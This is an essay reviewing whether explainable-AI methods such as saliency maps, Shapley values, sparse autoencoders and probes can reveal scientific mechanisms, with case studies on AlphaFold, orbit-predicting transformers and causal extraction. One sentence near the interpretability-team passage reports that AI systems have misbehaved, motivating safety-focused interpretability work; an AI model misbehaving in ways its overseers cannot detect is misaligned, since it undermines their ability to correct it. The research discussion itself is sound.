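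These results are from 2018, and some methods have done better in later tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all the ones that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a network that processes images in patches. The network's maps changed as they should, and the paper infers that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

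That inference goes too far, because a program that used the weights to generate a meaningless random pattern would pass the test. The test can rule out methods that are no use for finding out what a network has learned, but passing it shows only that a method's maps depend on the weights somehow.

### Scores that guarantee nothing

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are popular partly because they satisfy appealing mathematical conditions. One is completeness:

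Σ φ_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Another property is linearity, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with both properties can be no better than guessing at predicting how a network would respond to a change in its input.

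The idea behind the proof works with a single feature. Suppose that two lending models take only an applicant's income x, in some convenient unit:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 2x − 4 max(0, x − 0.75)

Both models give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires any such method to give an income of 1 the same score, 1, in both models. But a small rise from that income raises f and lowers g, so an applicant who took the positive score as advice to earn more would be right under f but wrong under g.

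The theorem extends this to models with many features, provided that the models are flexible enough to contain such bends, as most neural networks are. Suppose that someone uses only the attribution score to decide which of two behaviours a model has near x. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the probability of ruling out one that is absent. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit. But both quantities are worst cases over all the models the theorem covers, so the scores might still be informative for the networks that training produces.

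Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the explanation methods' scores would have predicted how the networks responded. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at predicting whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

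The image test was severe because it treated each pixel as a feature, while scientists usually care about regions. Even so, the results undermine the common practice of reading a score near zero as a sign that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that found Shapley values close to zero for certain eligibility criteria and concluded that those criteria had no effect on its measure of patients' survival. In the exclusive-or network, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), both Shapley values are 0, though changing either input would flip the answer.

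There is more reason to trust the caffeine study that Boge and Mosig discuss. The theorem applies to features that can take more than a few values, whereas a group of atoms is either present in a molecule or absent. More importantly, the chemists also counted how many compounds with a caffeine core acted on both proteins, and anyone could check that count without trusting the Shapley values.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something similar. For a small enough change to the input, the gradient always gives the right answer. For a larger change, they suggest deciding exactly what to find out about the model, then running the model on many altered inputs. This can be slow, but researchers can run the model as many times as they have time for.

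### Would perfect faithfulness be enough?

Suppose that all these problems were solved, so that scientists had a perfectly faithful explanation of a network that never made a wrong prediction. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this still would not justify a claim about how the phenomenon works. They describe a chain:

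phenomenon ← model ← explanation

Scientists judge a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither test compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works.

Oh and Jin support this with three cases. In one, DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish a patient's left from right. DeGrave's team confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were predictive only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. The maps correctly showed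 what the networks relied on, but researchers had to know where the images came from to see that the markers had nothing to do with the disease.

Next, suppose sick and healthy patients lie differently on the table in every hospital researchers can test. A network that detects posture and one that detects disease would make identical predictions, and more data of the same kind would never tell them apart. Researchers would need to scan a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, or edit an image to look that way. To do either, they must already know something about which features of an image reflect disease and which reflect posture.

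In the last case, a model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Two such models can have different internal structures, like the two exclusive-or networks, only one of which has an "and" unit. If the phenomenon itself involves an "and" step, a faithful explanation of a network describes the phenomenon correctly only if that network has the "and" unit. A scientist who has only one of the networks can't tell whether its explanation also fits the phenomenon, so if her belief about the phenomenon is true, it is true by luck.

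Oh and Jin argue that if engineers build the right causal structure into a network before training it, they are still relying on outside knowledge, just at an earlier stage. Below the level of detail the engineers have fixed, the network may still work in its own way. Oh and Jin conclude that XAI can supply candidate hypotheses if outside evidence supports them, but cannot by itself establish how a phenomenon is structured. They do not say what would count as good outside evidence.

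The argument is sound but narrow. Oh and Jin themselves say that a scientist would not publish a mechanism on the basis of an accurate network and a faithful attribution alone. The argument also does not show that the two together provide no evidence. A working pregnancy test, read correctly, can still give a false positive, but a positive result is good evidence because false positives are rare. Similarly, a faithful explanation would be good evidence about a phenomenon if accurate networks usually shared the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin could fairly reply that we would need more outside knowledge to know how often they do.

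Their posture example also shows why faithfulness is useful. A hospital cannot tell from the predictions which of the two networks it has bought, but it can tell from a faithful explanation, and any radiologist would know which network to worry about.

### Steps, features and sparse autoencoders

Occlusion and Shapley values, with a baseline of (0, 0), give both exclusive-or networks the same scores, because these methods use only the outputs for the four possible inputs. To tell the networks apart, researchers have to look at the hidden units. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by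 layer. The explanation "It adds the inputs and subtracts twice their 'and'" is behaviourally faithful to both networks, but explanatorily faithful only to Boge's.

In a large network it is much less clear what should count as a step. Single units often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features than units stores the features as overlapping directions in a layer's activity. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to reconstruct the activity h of one layer of the first:

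z = max(0, W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ z_i

The list z usually has many more entries than h, and the penalty λ keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one input. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers name by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that these features can be easier to interpret than single neurons but are not the only way to divide up a network's activity. For example, suppose the activity of a layer with two units is (1, 0) for photographs with only a ragged border, (0, 1) for those with only a ruler, and (1, 1) for those with both. An autoencoder with two features can reconstruct all of these from "border" and "ruler". If it has room for a third feature, it can add "border with ruler", halfway between the other two. With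 every direction scaled to length one, this lowers the penalty for a photograph with both signs from 2λ to 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, and the network itself may do nothing special with the combination.

In 2024, sparse autoencoders were far from perfect at reconstructing the activity of real networks. Bushnaq (2024), in the LessWrong thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activity in a language model with a reconstruction from the best autoencoders of the time usually made the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody really knew how to evaluate the quality of sparse autoencoders.

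Some researchers now doubt that networks need untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the famous evidence for superposition was misread. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of what Cammarata counts as separate neuron responses had one main function, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable. The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

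If this holds up, researchers will at least have fixed units to start from, because everyone who examines the same network finds the same neurons. But the percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits, and researchers can know when a neuron becomes active without knowing what it contributes.

### What interventions add

Hu and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability with neuroscience, which has spent decades learning not to read too much into a neuron that responds to faces. They propose five principles:

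1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
4. Find out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Repeat the analysis under other conditions and in other networks to see what stays the same, and then reconsider the original choice of what to study.

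They add a warning that applies throughout, which is that results depend on how researchers measure.

The exclusive-or network illustrates the principles about use and function. Suppose we add a third hidden unit that computes "and" exactly as the second does, but has an output weight of 0. A concept probe would find "and" in both units. Deleting the third unit changes nothing, so the network does not use it. If we delete the second unit instead, the answer for (1, 1) changes from 0 to 2 and the other three answers stay the same. This result is more informative than a general loss of accuracy because it is exactly what we would expect if the unit's function is to cancel the total when both inputs are present.

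Interventions on large systems can mislead. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region stopped the birds singing because the sudden change disrupted other regions downstream. Birds that lost the region permanently soon recovered. Deleting an attention head from a language model can mislead in the opposite way. Later parts of the model can partly make up for the loss, so an important head may look dispensable.

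Comparing several interventions can reveal what a single one would miss. During the delay before a mouse makes a planned movement, a motor region in both halves of its brain holds preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, activity in that half soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Together, these results showed that each half can restore the other.

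### Is there only one correct mechanism?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's behaviour has a unique underlying explanation for researchers to find. This is obviously true in one sense, since a file contains all the weights and arithmetic. It is less obviously true of the kind of description a scientist could use.

The first hidden unit of the exclusive-or network gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four combinations of inputs, and the second gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is "and". The network can be described as counting the inputs that are on and subtracting 2 if both are. It can be described equally accurately as computing "or" and subtracting "and", because the first unit minus the second gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is "or". Both descriptions fit the weights, every activation, and the result of any change to the two units.

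The difference is only one of wording for an engineer, but if the inputs were two genes and the output a disease, it would change what biologists looked for in the cell. The first description suggests a dose that does harm until something cancels it at the highest level. The second suggests that either gene alone is enough to cause the disease, but that the two block each other. Someone who follows Cammarata and takes neurons as the natural units would choose the first description, but nothing about the disease supports that choice.

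Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same when the method changes. When researchers train several sparse autoencoders separately, individual features may differ while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. In the photograph example, both sets of features span the same plane. Scientists can report that plane as a stable result, but it is harder to form a hypothesis from a plane than from a single feature such as a ragged border.

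Researchers cannot yet fully explain how large networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, but found this difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, though these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

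These decisions are only weak evidence about what is possible in principle. A more pressing reason Lindsey gives for the change is that AI systems have misbehaved and somebody needs to find out why.

### How much faithfulness does science need?

Scientists rarely need a complete explanation of a network, and how faithful a partial explanation must be depends on how they use it. It can be less faithful if they use it to find ideas that they will test in the laboratory anyway.

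Before reporting that a network relies on a feature, researchers should predict the effect of changing it, make that change in new inputs, and compare the result with that of an equally large but irrelevant change. The test with swapped X-ray markers and random patches is a good example. Claims about how the network computes its answer need more evidence, including interventions whose results would differ if a rival explanation were true, and the same result in networks trained from different starting weights.

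Showing that a network does not rely on a feature is the hardest task. Scientists will often want to show this, since a discovery has little value if it might only reflect the network's use of the ruler. In the network that takes the larger of two signs, the ruler makes no difference until the border is smooth enough, so a researcher who tested only ragged moles would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the ruler. With 20 features that can each be present or absent, there are more than a million combinations in which a dependence might appear. Chang and colleagues could rule out any useful information besides the mass for one of their hypothetical particles, but only because they already knew from theory which variable to remove.

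## Does a model that predicts well contain the mechanism?

Suppose that two quantities, x₁ and x₂, have been equal in every case scientists have recorded, and that the outcome has always been twice their shared value. Three networks trained on these records might compute 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Their predictions would agree on every record, but with a baseline of (0, 0) their Shapley values would not:

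| Model | Score of x₁ at (1, 1) | Score of x₂ at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2x₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each pair of scores is correct about what its model relies on, but scientists can't tell from any of them whether the outcome depends on x₁, on x₂, on both, or on a third factor that also keeps x₁ and x₂ equal. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Scientists would need a case like the one in the last column, where they set x₁ to 1 and hold x₂ at 0.

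Training can't settle it either. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Because its inputs are always equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If w₁ starts at 0.6 and w₂ at 0, they end at 1.3 and 0.7. These are also the Shapley values at (1, 1), so the difference between the two Shapley values comes entirely from the initial weights.

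Real quantities are rarely equal in every case, but they are often closely related. For example, a protein's shape depends on the forces between its atoms, and evolution has left traces of that shape in the sequences of related proteins. A network might predict the shape from these traces while learning very little about the forces.

### How AlphaFold uses evolution

If two residues (amino acids in a protein's chain) touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can favour a compensating mutation in the other, so the two tend to change together over many generations. Biologists find such pairs by lining up the sequences of related proteins in a multiple sequence alignment. The AlphaFold networks take an alignment as input. But the sequences of related proteins play no part when a chain folds in a cell, so the alignment is evidence about the protein's shape and not a cause of it.

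DeepMind entered the first AlphaFold in CASP in 2018. It predicted the distances between pairs of residues, and a separate procedure then bent a model of the chain until its distances fitted the predictions. The developers used integrated gradients to see which inputs affected particular predicted distances in one protein. Only a few inputs were important, and most of these concerned residues that were themselves in contact, often in the same stretches of the chain as the pair in question. The developers inferred that the network identified some contacts early and used them to refine its other predictions.

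This is a plausible account of the computation, but it resembles how people solve a jigsaw more than how a chain folds. The attributions describe how evidence about one part of the finished shape bears on another. They don't show which part forms first or what pulls it together.

AlphaFold2 drew the same complaint. Philip Ball, for example, remarked that it evades the folding problem. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) adds that the network reveals nothing about why only some sequences fold. Predicting a structure, describing how it forms and explaining why only some sequences fold are separate problems, and a network could have learned something useful about one without learning about the others.

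### Recognising a good structure

A protein tends to settle into a shape with low free energy. Predicting that shape from physics requires calculating the energy of any candidate shape and finding the one with the lowest energy among an astronomical number. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold2 had learned to calculate the energy and needed the alignment of related sequences only for the search.

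To test this, they replaced the alignment with a candidate structure, supplied through an input meant for the known structures of related proteins. They hid the candidate's own sequence and most of its side chains, so that the network's output would depend on whether the target sequence suited the shape. Then they multiplied the network's two confidence scores by a measure of how closely its output resembled the candidate. They ranked thousands of candidates for each of 133 proteins this way, and compared the rankings with the candidates' real quality.

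The table shows each method's average rank correlation and the average quality of its top-ranked candidate. Quality is the TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match with the real structure.

| Method | Rank correlation with quality | TM-score of top choice |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 without alignments | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, an energy function designed by hand | 0.760 | 0.901 |

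When AlphaFold2 was given neither an alignment nor a candidate structure, its predictions had an average TM-score of only 0.408. So it could identify a good structure that it could not find. When Roney and Ovchinnikov used one copy of the network to generate structures and another to score them, the TM-score improved by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins. We would expect this improvement if the difficulty was in searching for structures.

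The experiment is good evidence that AlphaFold2 does more than translate alignments into shapes, but weaker evidence that it learned physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" to mean a function whose optimum is near the real structure, not a literal thermodynamic free energy. A function could meet that definition by measuring how much a candidate structure resembles those that similar stretches of sequence usually form.

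*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, a study of how AlphaFold scores one protein's binding partners, also finds evidence that AlphaFold has learned an energy function. It concludes that this function probably resembles the natural one only near its minima, which correspond to finished structures. How a protein folds depends on half-folded states and the energy barriers between them, which are very rare in a training set of finished structures. AlphaFold2 may therefore have learned something real about finished structures but very little about the process of folding.

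### Confidence as a measure of movement

Proteins also move after folding, but AlphaFold2 was not trained to predict these movements. If its outputs still contain information about them, the network may have learned more than a catalogue of shapes. *AlphaFold2 models indicate that protein sequence determines both structure and dynamics* (Guo, Perminov et al., 2022), which Boge and Mosig cite, compares AlphaFold2's confidence in each residue with that residue's movement in a 100-nanosecond simulation. Guo and colleagues reversed the confidence scale, so a high score meant low confidence.

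For nine proteins and protein complexes with known relatives, the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, with the highest for a small antifreeze protein. The researchers also tested a disordered protein, which has no fixed shape, and a protein with a randomised sequence. Neither had any relatives in the database, and their correlations were only 0.03 and 0.12.

One explanation for the high correlations is that the network has learned how proteins move. A less interesting one is that flexible parts are hard to predict because they have no single position, and the network has learned when its predictions are likely to be poor. Both explanations fit the nine successes. The two failures suggest that anything the network has learned about movement depends heavily on the alignment, though two proteins are too few to be sure.

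Results on other proteins are mixed. *Sampling alternative conformational states of transporters and receptors with AlphaFold2* found that the residues that differed most across 50 varied structures of a protein were usually the ones that really move, but that this variation did not correlate with the network's confidence scores. *Effective Molecular Dynamics from Neural Network-Based Structure Prediction Models* reports that some regions that fold only when they bind a partner can get high scores, as if they were always folded. A biologist can use low confidence as a hint that a region moves, but would need a simulation or an experiment to be sure.

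### What later studies of AlphaFold found

*AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) examined AlphaFold 3 at four stages of its computation, using 400 proteins whose structures became public after its training data ended. Simple linear probes recovered the distances between residues better at the end of the computation (R² = 0.47) than at the beginning (R² = 0.31). An R² of 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means none. The probes did about equally well on the 200 proteins with little similarity to anything in the training set, so the network had learned something more general than a list of known proteins.

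Removing the alignments lowered AlphaFold 3's average TM-score from 0.94 to 0.54. A small set of very distant relatives was enough to stabilise the network's internal representations. Feldman and Skolnick conclude that AlphaFold 3 works much like an advanced fold-recognition system, which identifies a protein's kind of fold instead of working it out from forces.

The drop does not refute Roney and Ovchinnikov, who also found that AlphaFold2 predicts badly without alignments. Mutations are a better test, because a few of them can greatly affect the forces that hold a protein together while hardly affecting which family it belongs to. Feldman and Skolnick cite earlier work in which AlphaFold's predicted structure barely changed after mutations that should have badly destabilised the protein. This is the strongest evidence here that the networks rely more on family resemblance than on energy.

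There is some evidence that a model that predicts well can contain the mechanism. In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) weakened and slightly smoothed the network's weights, one block of layers after another, and watched the predicted structures fall apart. Ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, lost its contacts in the same order as when chemists unfold it in the laboratory. Random noise of equal strength produced broken chains instead. Mehta also cites Chang and Perez, who ran AlphaFold2 repeatedly without alignments and got intermediate structures that agreed with experiments on folding.

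If results like these held for many proteins, they would be hard to explain as fold recognition alone. So far the order of unfolding comes from only one protein, and Mehta had to use unusually small alignments for the weights to have enough effect. The contacts that break last may also be the most strictly conserved in evolution, in which case the network could have learned their order from sequences. Mehta's two other proteins were less encouraging. KaiB, a protein from a bacterial clock, can take two quite different folds. AlphaFold2 normally predicts only one, and no amount of perturbation produced the other. For the disordered protein α-synuclein, each of the five versions of the network gave a different answer.

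Proteins like KaiB are a useful test because one sequence has two correct shapes, so a network that had learned the forces that fold proteins should be able to predict both. AlphaFold sometimes predicts the second shape. In a 2024 study cited in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), Chakravarty and colleagues attributed these successes to memorised structures.

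Engineers can also train a network on physics directly. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a model trained to predict a protein structure's energy as well as reconstruct its shape. The model needed the energy task to do well at reconstructing whole folds and at other tasks, such as predicting a protein's function. This supports the idea that a model trained only to predict shapes misses some of the physics, although the engineers had to supply the energies.

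### Orbits without gravity

It is hard to tell whether AlphaFold contains the mechanism of folding partly because nobody can write that mechanism down in full. Planets are easier. Johannes Kepler found that they move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

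They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

In Newtonian mechanics, the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies in a solar system make up its state and determine what happens next. A network that had organised its knowledge around this state should use it when learning something new. To test whether their network did, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on each of 100 small made-up datasets, in which the right answer was a simple function of the state, and looked at how it generalised. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

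They also trained it to predict the force on a planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula that fitted the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
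| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time. The transformer's formulas are nonsense, and three of them leave out distance.

The formulas deserve little weight because a program that searches for equations will return one even when the data are mostly error. The test may also have been somewhat unfair. The comparison model was given each planet's mass, but the positions reveal very little about mass, since a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path around the same star. The positions do reveal distance, though, so a network that had learned gravity should at least have produced a force that weakens with distance.

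The board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had learned only as much about the board as it needed to identify legal moves. On new tasks, the transformer trained on millions of games was no better at treating identical boards alike than one that started from random weights (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect).

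### A better predictor with a worse explanation

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as any others. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a network that represents positions this roughly can hardly calculate the distances between them.

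Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. Newton's law makes two positions enough, at least when the time step Δt is short:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t)

In this formula r(t) is the planet's position, and a(t) is its acceleration, which depends only on where the planet is. With many more positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Linear probes for the two kinds of quantity gave these approximate results:

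| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same kind of network can learn something closer to Newton's forces or to Kepler's ellipses, depending on how much of the past its input covers. The networks with longer inputs were closer to Kepler. They also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two, so a scientist who chose the most accurate network would have chosen one of these.

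The more accurate network contained less of the mechanism. This experiment therefore shows, about as clearly as an experiment can, that accurate prediction does not guarantee that a model contains the mechanism.

The reply is less reassuring about how scientists could get a mechanism when they want one. In the formula for two positions, the acceleration is the only thing the network isn't given, so a network that predicts well has to compute something equivalent. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law has this form. Beisbart's phrase "explanation in, explanation out" applies to their work as well, though they built in much less than the team that built Newton's other laws into its network. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes could find force only because they knew to look for it.

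Kepler's ellipses were still a real discovery, and Newton used them. An astronomer who first learned of them by applying XAI to a network would have answered the content question, but someone like Newton would have to answer the world question.

### Features in models of proteins and cells

Biologists have found more encouraging evidence in networks trained on sequences. A protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids, much as an ordinary language model fills in words, without labels for what each part of a protein does. Posner and colleagues report using sparse autoencoders to recover features from one such model, ESM-2, that match known binding sites and structural motifs, which are folding patterns that recur in many proteins.

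Biologists can check these matches against databases of annotated proteins, which makes them much more reliable than a researcher's impression of a heatmap. But a match shows only that the feature is active where the binding site is. The feature might respond to a sequence that evolution has preserved there and contain no information about how anything binds. To find out whether the feature is related to binding, researchers would have to alter the protein as well as the network.

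*RumiFold* (2026) tests whether learning about structure helps a language model with function. Engineers taught the model to fold proteins, starting from the features of another protein model, ESM-C. In those original features, a protein's nearest neighbours shared its class of function 37% of the time. After training on both folding and function, this rose to 69%. A control model trained on function alone did worse than the original features on all 17 tasks, so training on folding contributed to the gain.

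Training on folding alone helped less. When the researchers used nearest neighbours to look up descriptions of a protein's function, the original features scored 0.435, those trained on folding scored 0.455, and those also trained on function scored 0.523. A model that learns shapes evidently learns a little about what proteins do, which makes sense because function depends on shape. But most of the improvement in this test came only after engineers supplied labels for function.

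Models of single cells have done worse. They learn from records of which genes are active together, and biologists hoped they would discover which genes control which. Posner and colleagues cite a study in which the attention patterns of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT, reflected which genes are active together rather than the pathways by which one gene regulates another. In another study, models of this kind were no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

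The contrast may have to do with the data. A binding site is a visible pattern in a sequence, so a network that finds the pattern has found what biologists were looking for. Whether one gene regulates another depends on what would happen if someone switched the first gene off, and records of undisturbed cells contain little direct evidence of that. Two genes that always switch on together are like x₁ and x₂.

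### Extracting causes from a predictive model

Some XAI methods are still designed to extract causes from a network. *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (Buijsman, 2023) examines methods that reduce a network to a small causal model, with a few named variables and arrows between them. In one method, researchers propose such a model, match its variables to parts of the network, then make corresponding changes to both and check whether the results agree. Wu and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for the task of judging whether a price lay between two limits. Causal models with at most two intermediate variables matched its behaviour in 85% of test cases.

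This is a demanding test of faithfulness because it checks the proposed steps as well as the outputs. Buijsman agrees that the result is also a candidate explanation of the phenomenon when its variables represent physical quantities. But he expects many candidates to be wrong, because the arrows describe dependencies inside the network.

His main example is a program that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma, because the hospital had sent those patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. A perfectly faithful causal model of the program would include an arrow from asthma to survival.

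Buijsman calls the treatment a confounder, meaning something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. More precisely, it is a step between them, because the patients were treated because of their asthma. So the causal arrow from asthma to the outcome is correct in a way, as a description of what happened in that hospital. But patients could die if doctors read it as a fact about lungs and sent them home.

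Ice cream is a better example of a confounder. Sales of ice cream rise and fall with the number of drownings because hot weather increases both. Let X be the temperature, T ice-cream sales and y drownings, and suppose that in convenient units

T = X + E₂

y = X + E₁

where X, E₁ and E₂ are independent and each has a variance of 1. Ice cream has no effect on drowning here. But the line that best predicts y from T has a slope of 1/2, so a network that knew only the sales would rely on them, and a faithful explanation would say so.

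Double machine learning, which Buijsman recommends for such cases, uses one model to predict sales from temperature and another to predict drownings from temperature. It then subtracts each prediction from the actual values and compares the remainders, E₂ and E₁. These are unrelated, so the estimated effect is correctly 0. Cao and colleagues used the method to estimate how chemical dispersants help bacteria break down spilled oil, through the number of cells and their productivity.

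The correction works only if somebody has thought of the weather, measured it, and decided which way the arrows point. It also needs some variation in sales that the weather doesn't explain. If sales followed the temperature exactly, E₂ would be 0 and nothing would be left to compare, which is the same problem as with the equal variables.

Other programs try to learn the arrows from data. Buijsman describes one that trains many networks, each limited to the arrows of a different causal graph, and keeps the graph whose network imitates the data best. It found one true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. It also added the same false arrow in 95 runs. Repeating the analysis therefore did not guard against error, because the program could make the same mistake consistently.

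Buijsman still thinks extracted models are useful starting points, which scientists can correct through interventions. That seems right, and it makes the models much like Boge and Mosig's heatmaps, except that an arrow in a model is a more definite claim and so is easier to test.

### Telling a mechanism from a useful correlation

A good test uses a case in which the mechanism and the correlation lead to different predictions. To test the two kinds of orbit network, astronomers could simulate a passing star that gives the planet a sudden push. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep mixing the old orbit with the new one for some time, while a network that works from two positions should recover once both positions are from after the push. Liu and colleagues expect mechanistic networks to predict better in unfamiliar situations like this, but describe this as speculation.

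To test AlphaFold, biologists could choose pairs of mutations that look equally unusual for a protein's family but have very different effects on the protein's stability in the laboratory. A network that has learned the forces should tell the mutations in each pair apart, while one that relies on family resemblance would treat them alike. The test should use a network that engineers never trained on the effects of mutations, because one trained on a large table of measured mutations might pass by interpolating between them.

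Vafa and colleagues' approach of teaching a network a small new task is useful when researchers can't easily create such cases. It doesn't require interpreting the network's internal parts, but a failure is ambiguous, because the network may contain the mechanism without using it for the new task. Researchers also have to know which mechanism they are testing for, so the method suits known laws better than undiscovered ones.

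When the mechanism is unknown, scientists have to run the decisive test on the real system, for instance by switching off a gene that an XAI method has singled out. They need a hypothesis they can state and a variable they know how to change.

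## Can people understand a finding for which they have no concept?

If scientists have no concept for what a network has found, they cannot state a hypothesis about it or choose a variable to change. This is the hardest case for XAI and the one that worries Boge most.

Supporters of XAI can cite studies in which researchers examined a network and found a physical quantity in it. In most of these studies, the researchers already knew which quantity to look for. Known-answer tests like these, or the one with caffeine, are a good way to check that a method works at all. But they make XAI look more capable than it is, because recognising mass in a network's activity is much easier than coming up with the idea of mass.

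### Recognising a pendulum

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduces a network called SciNet. Its encoder compresses observations of a system into a few numbers, called the latent representation. Its decoder receives these numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be in five seconds, and has to answer without access to the original observations. If SciNet predicts well, the numbers must contain the information about the system needed to answer. Training also encourages the numbers to vary independently, so that each might correspond to one physical quantity.

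The researchers gave SciNet three latent units and trained it on simulated recordings of damped pendulums. One unit came to track the damping, another the frequency, and the third did almost nothing. The researchers learned this by plotting each unit's activity against the constants in the textbook equation. Boge objects that identifying what the units tracked was easy only because they already knew which variables to plot.

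Someone who had never heard of damping might still have learned something about what one latent number represented by raising it, leaving the others alone, and seeing the predicted swings die away sooner. Iten and colleagues suggest this kind of experiment when nobody has a hypothesis. It would work well for a pendulum, because anyone can see what has changed about a swing, but it would be less useful if the output were the probability that a collision is interesting.

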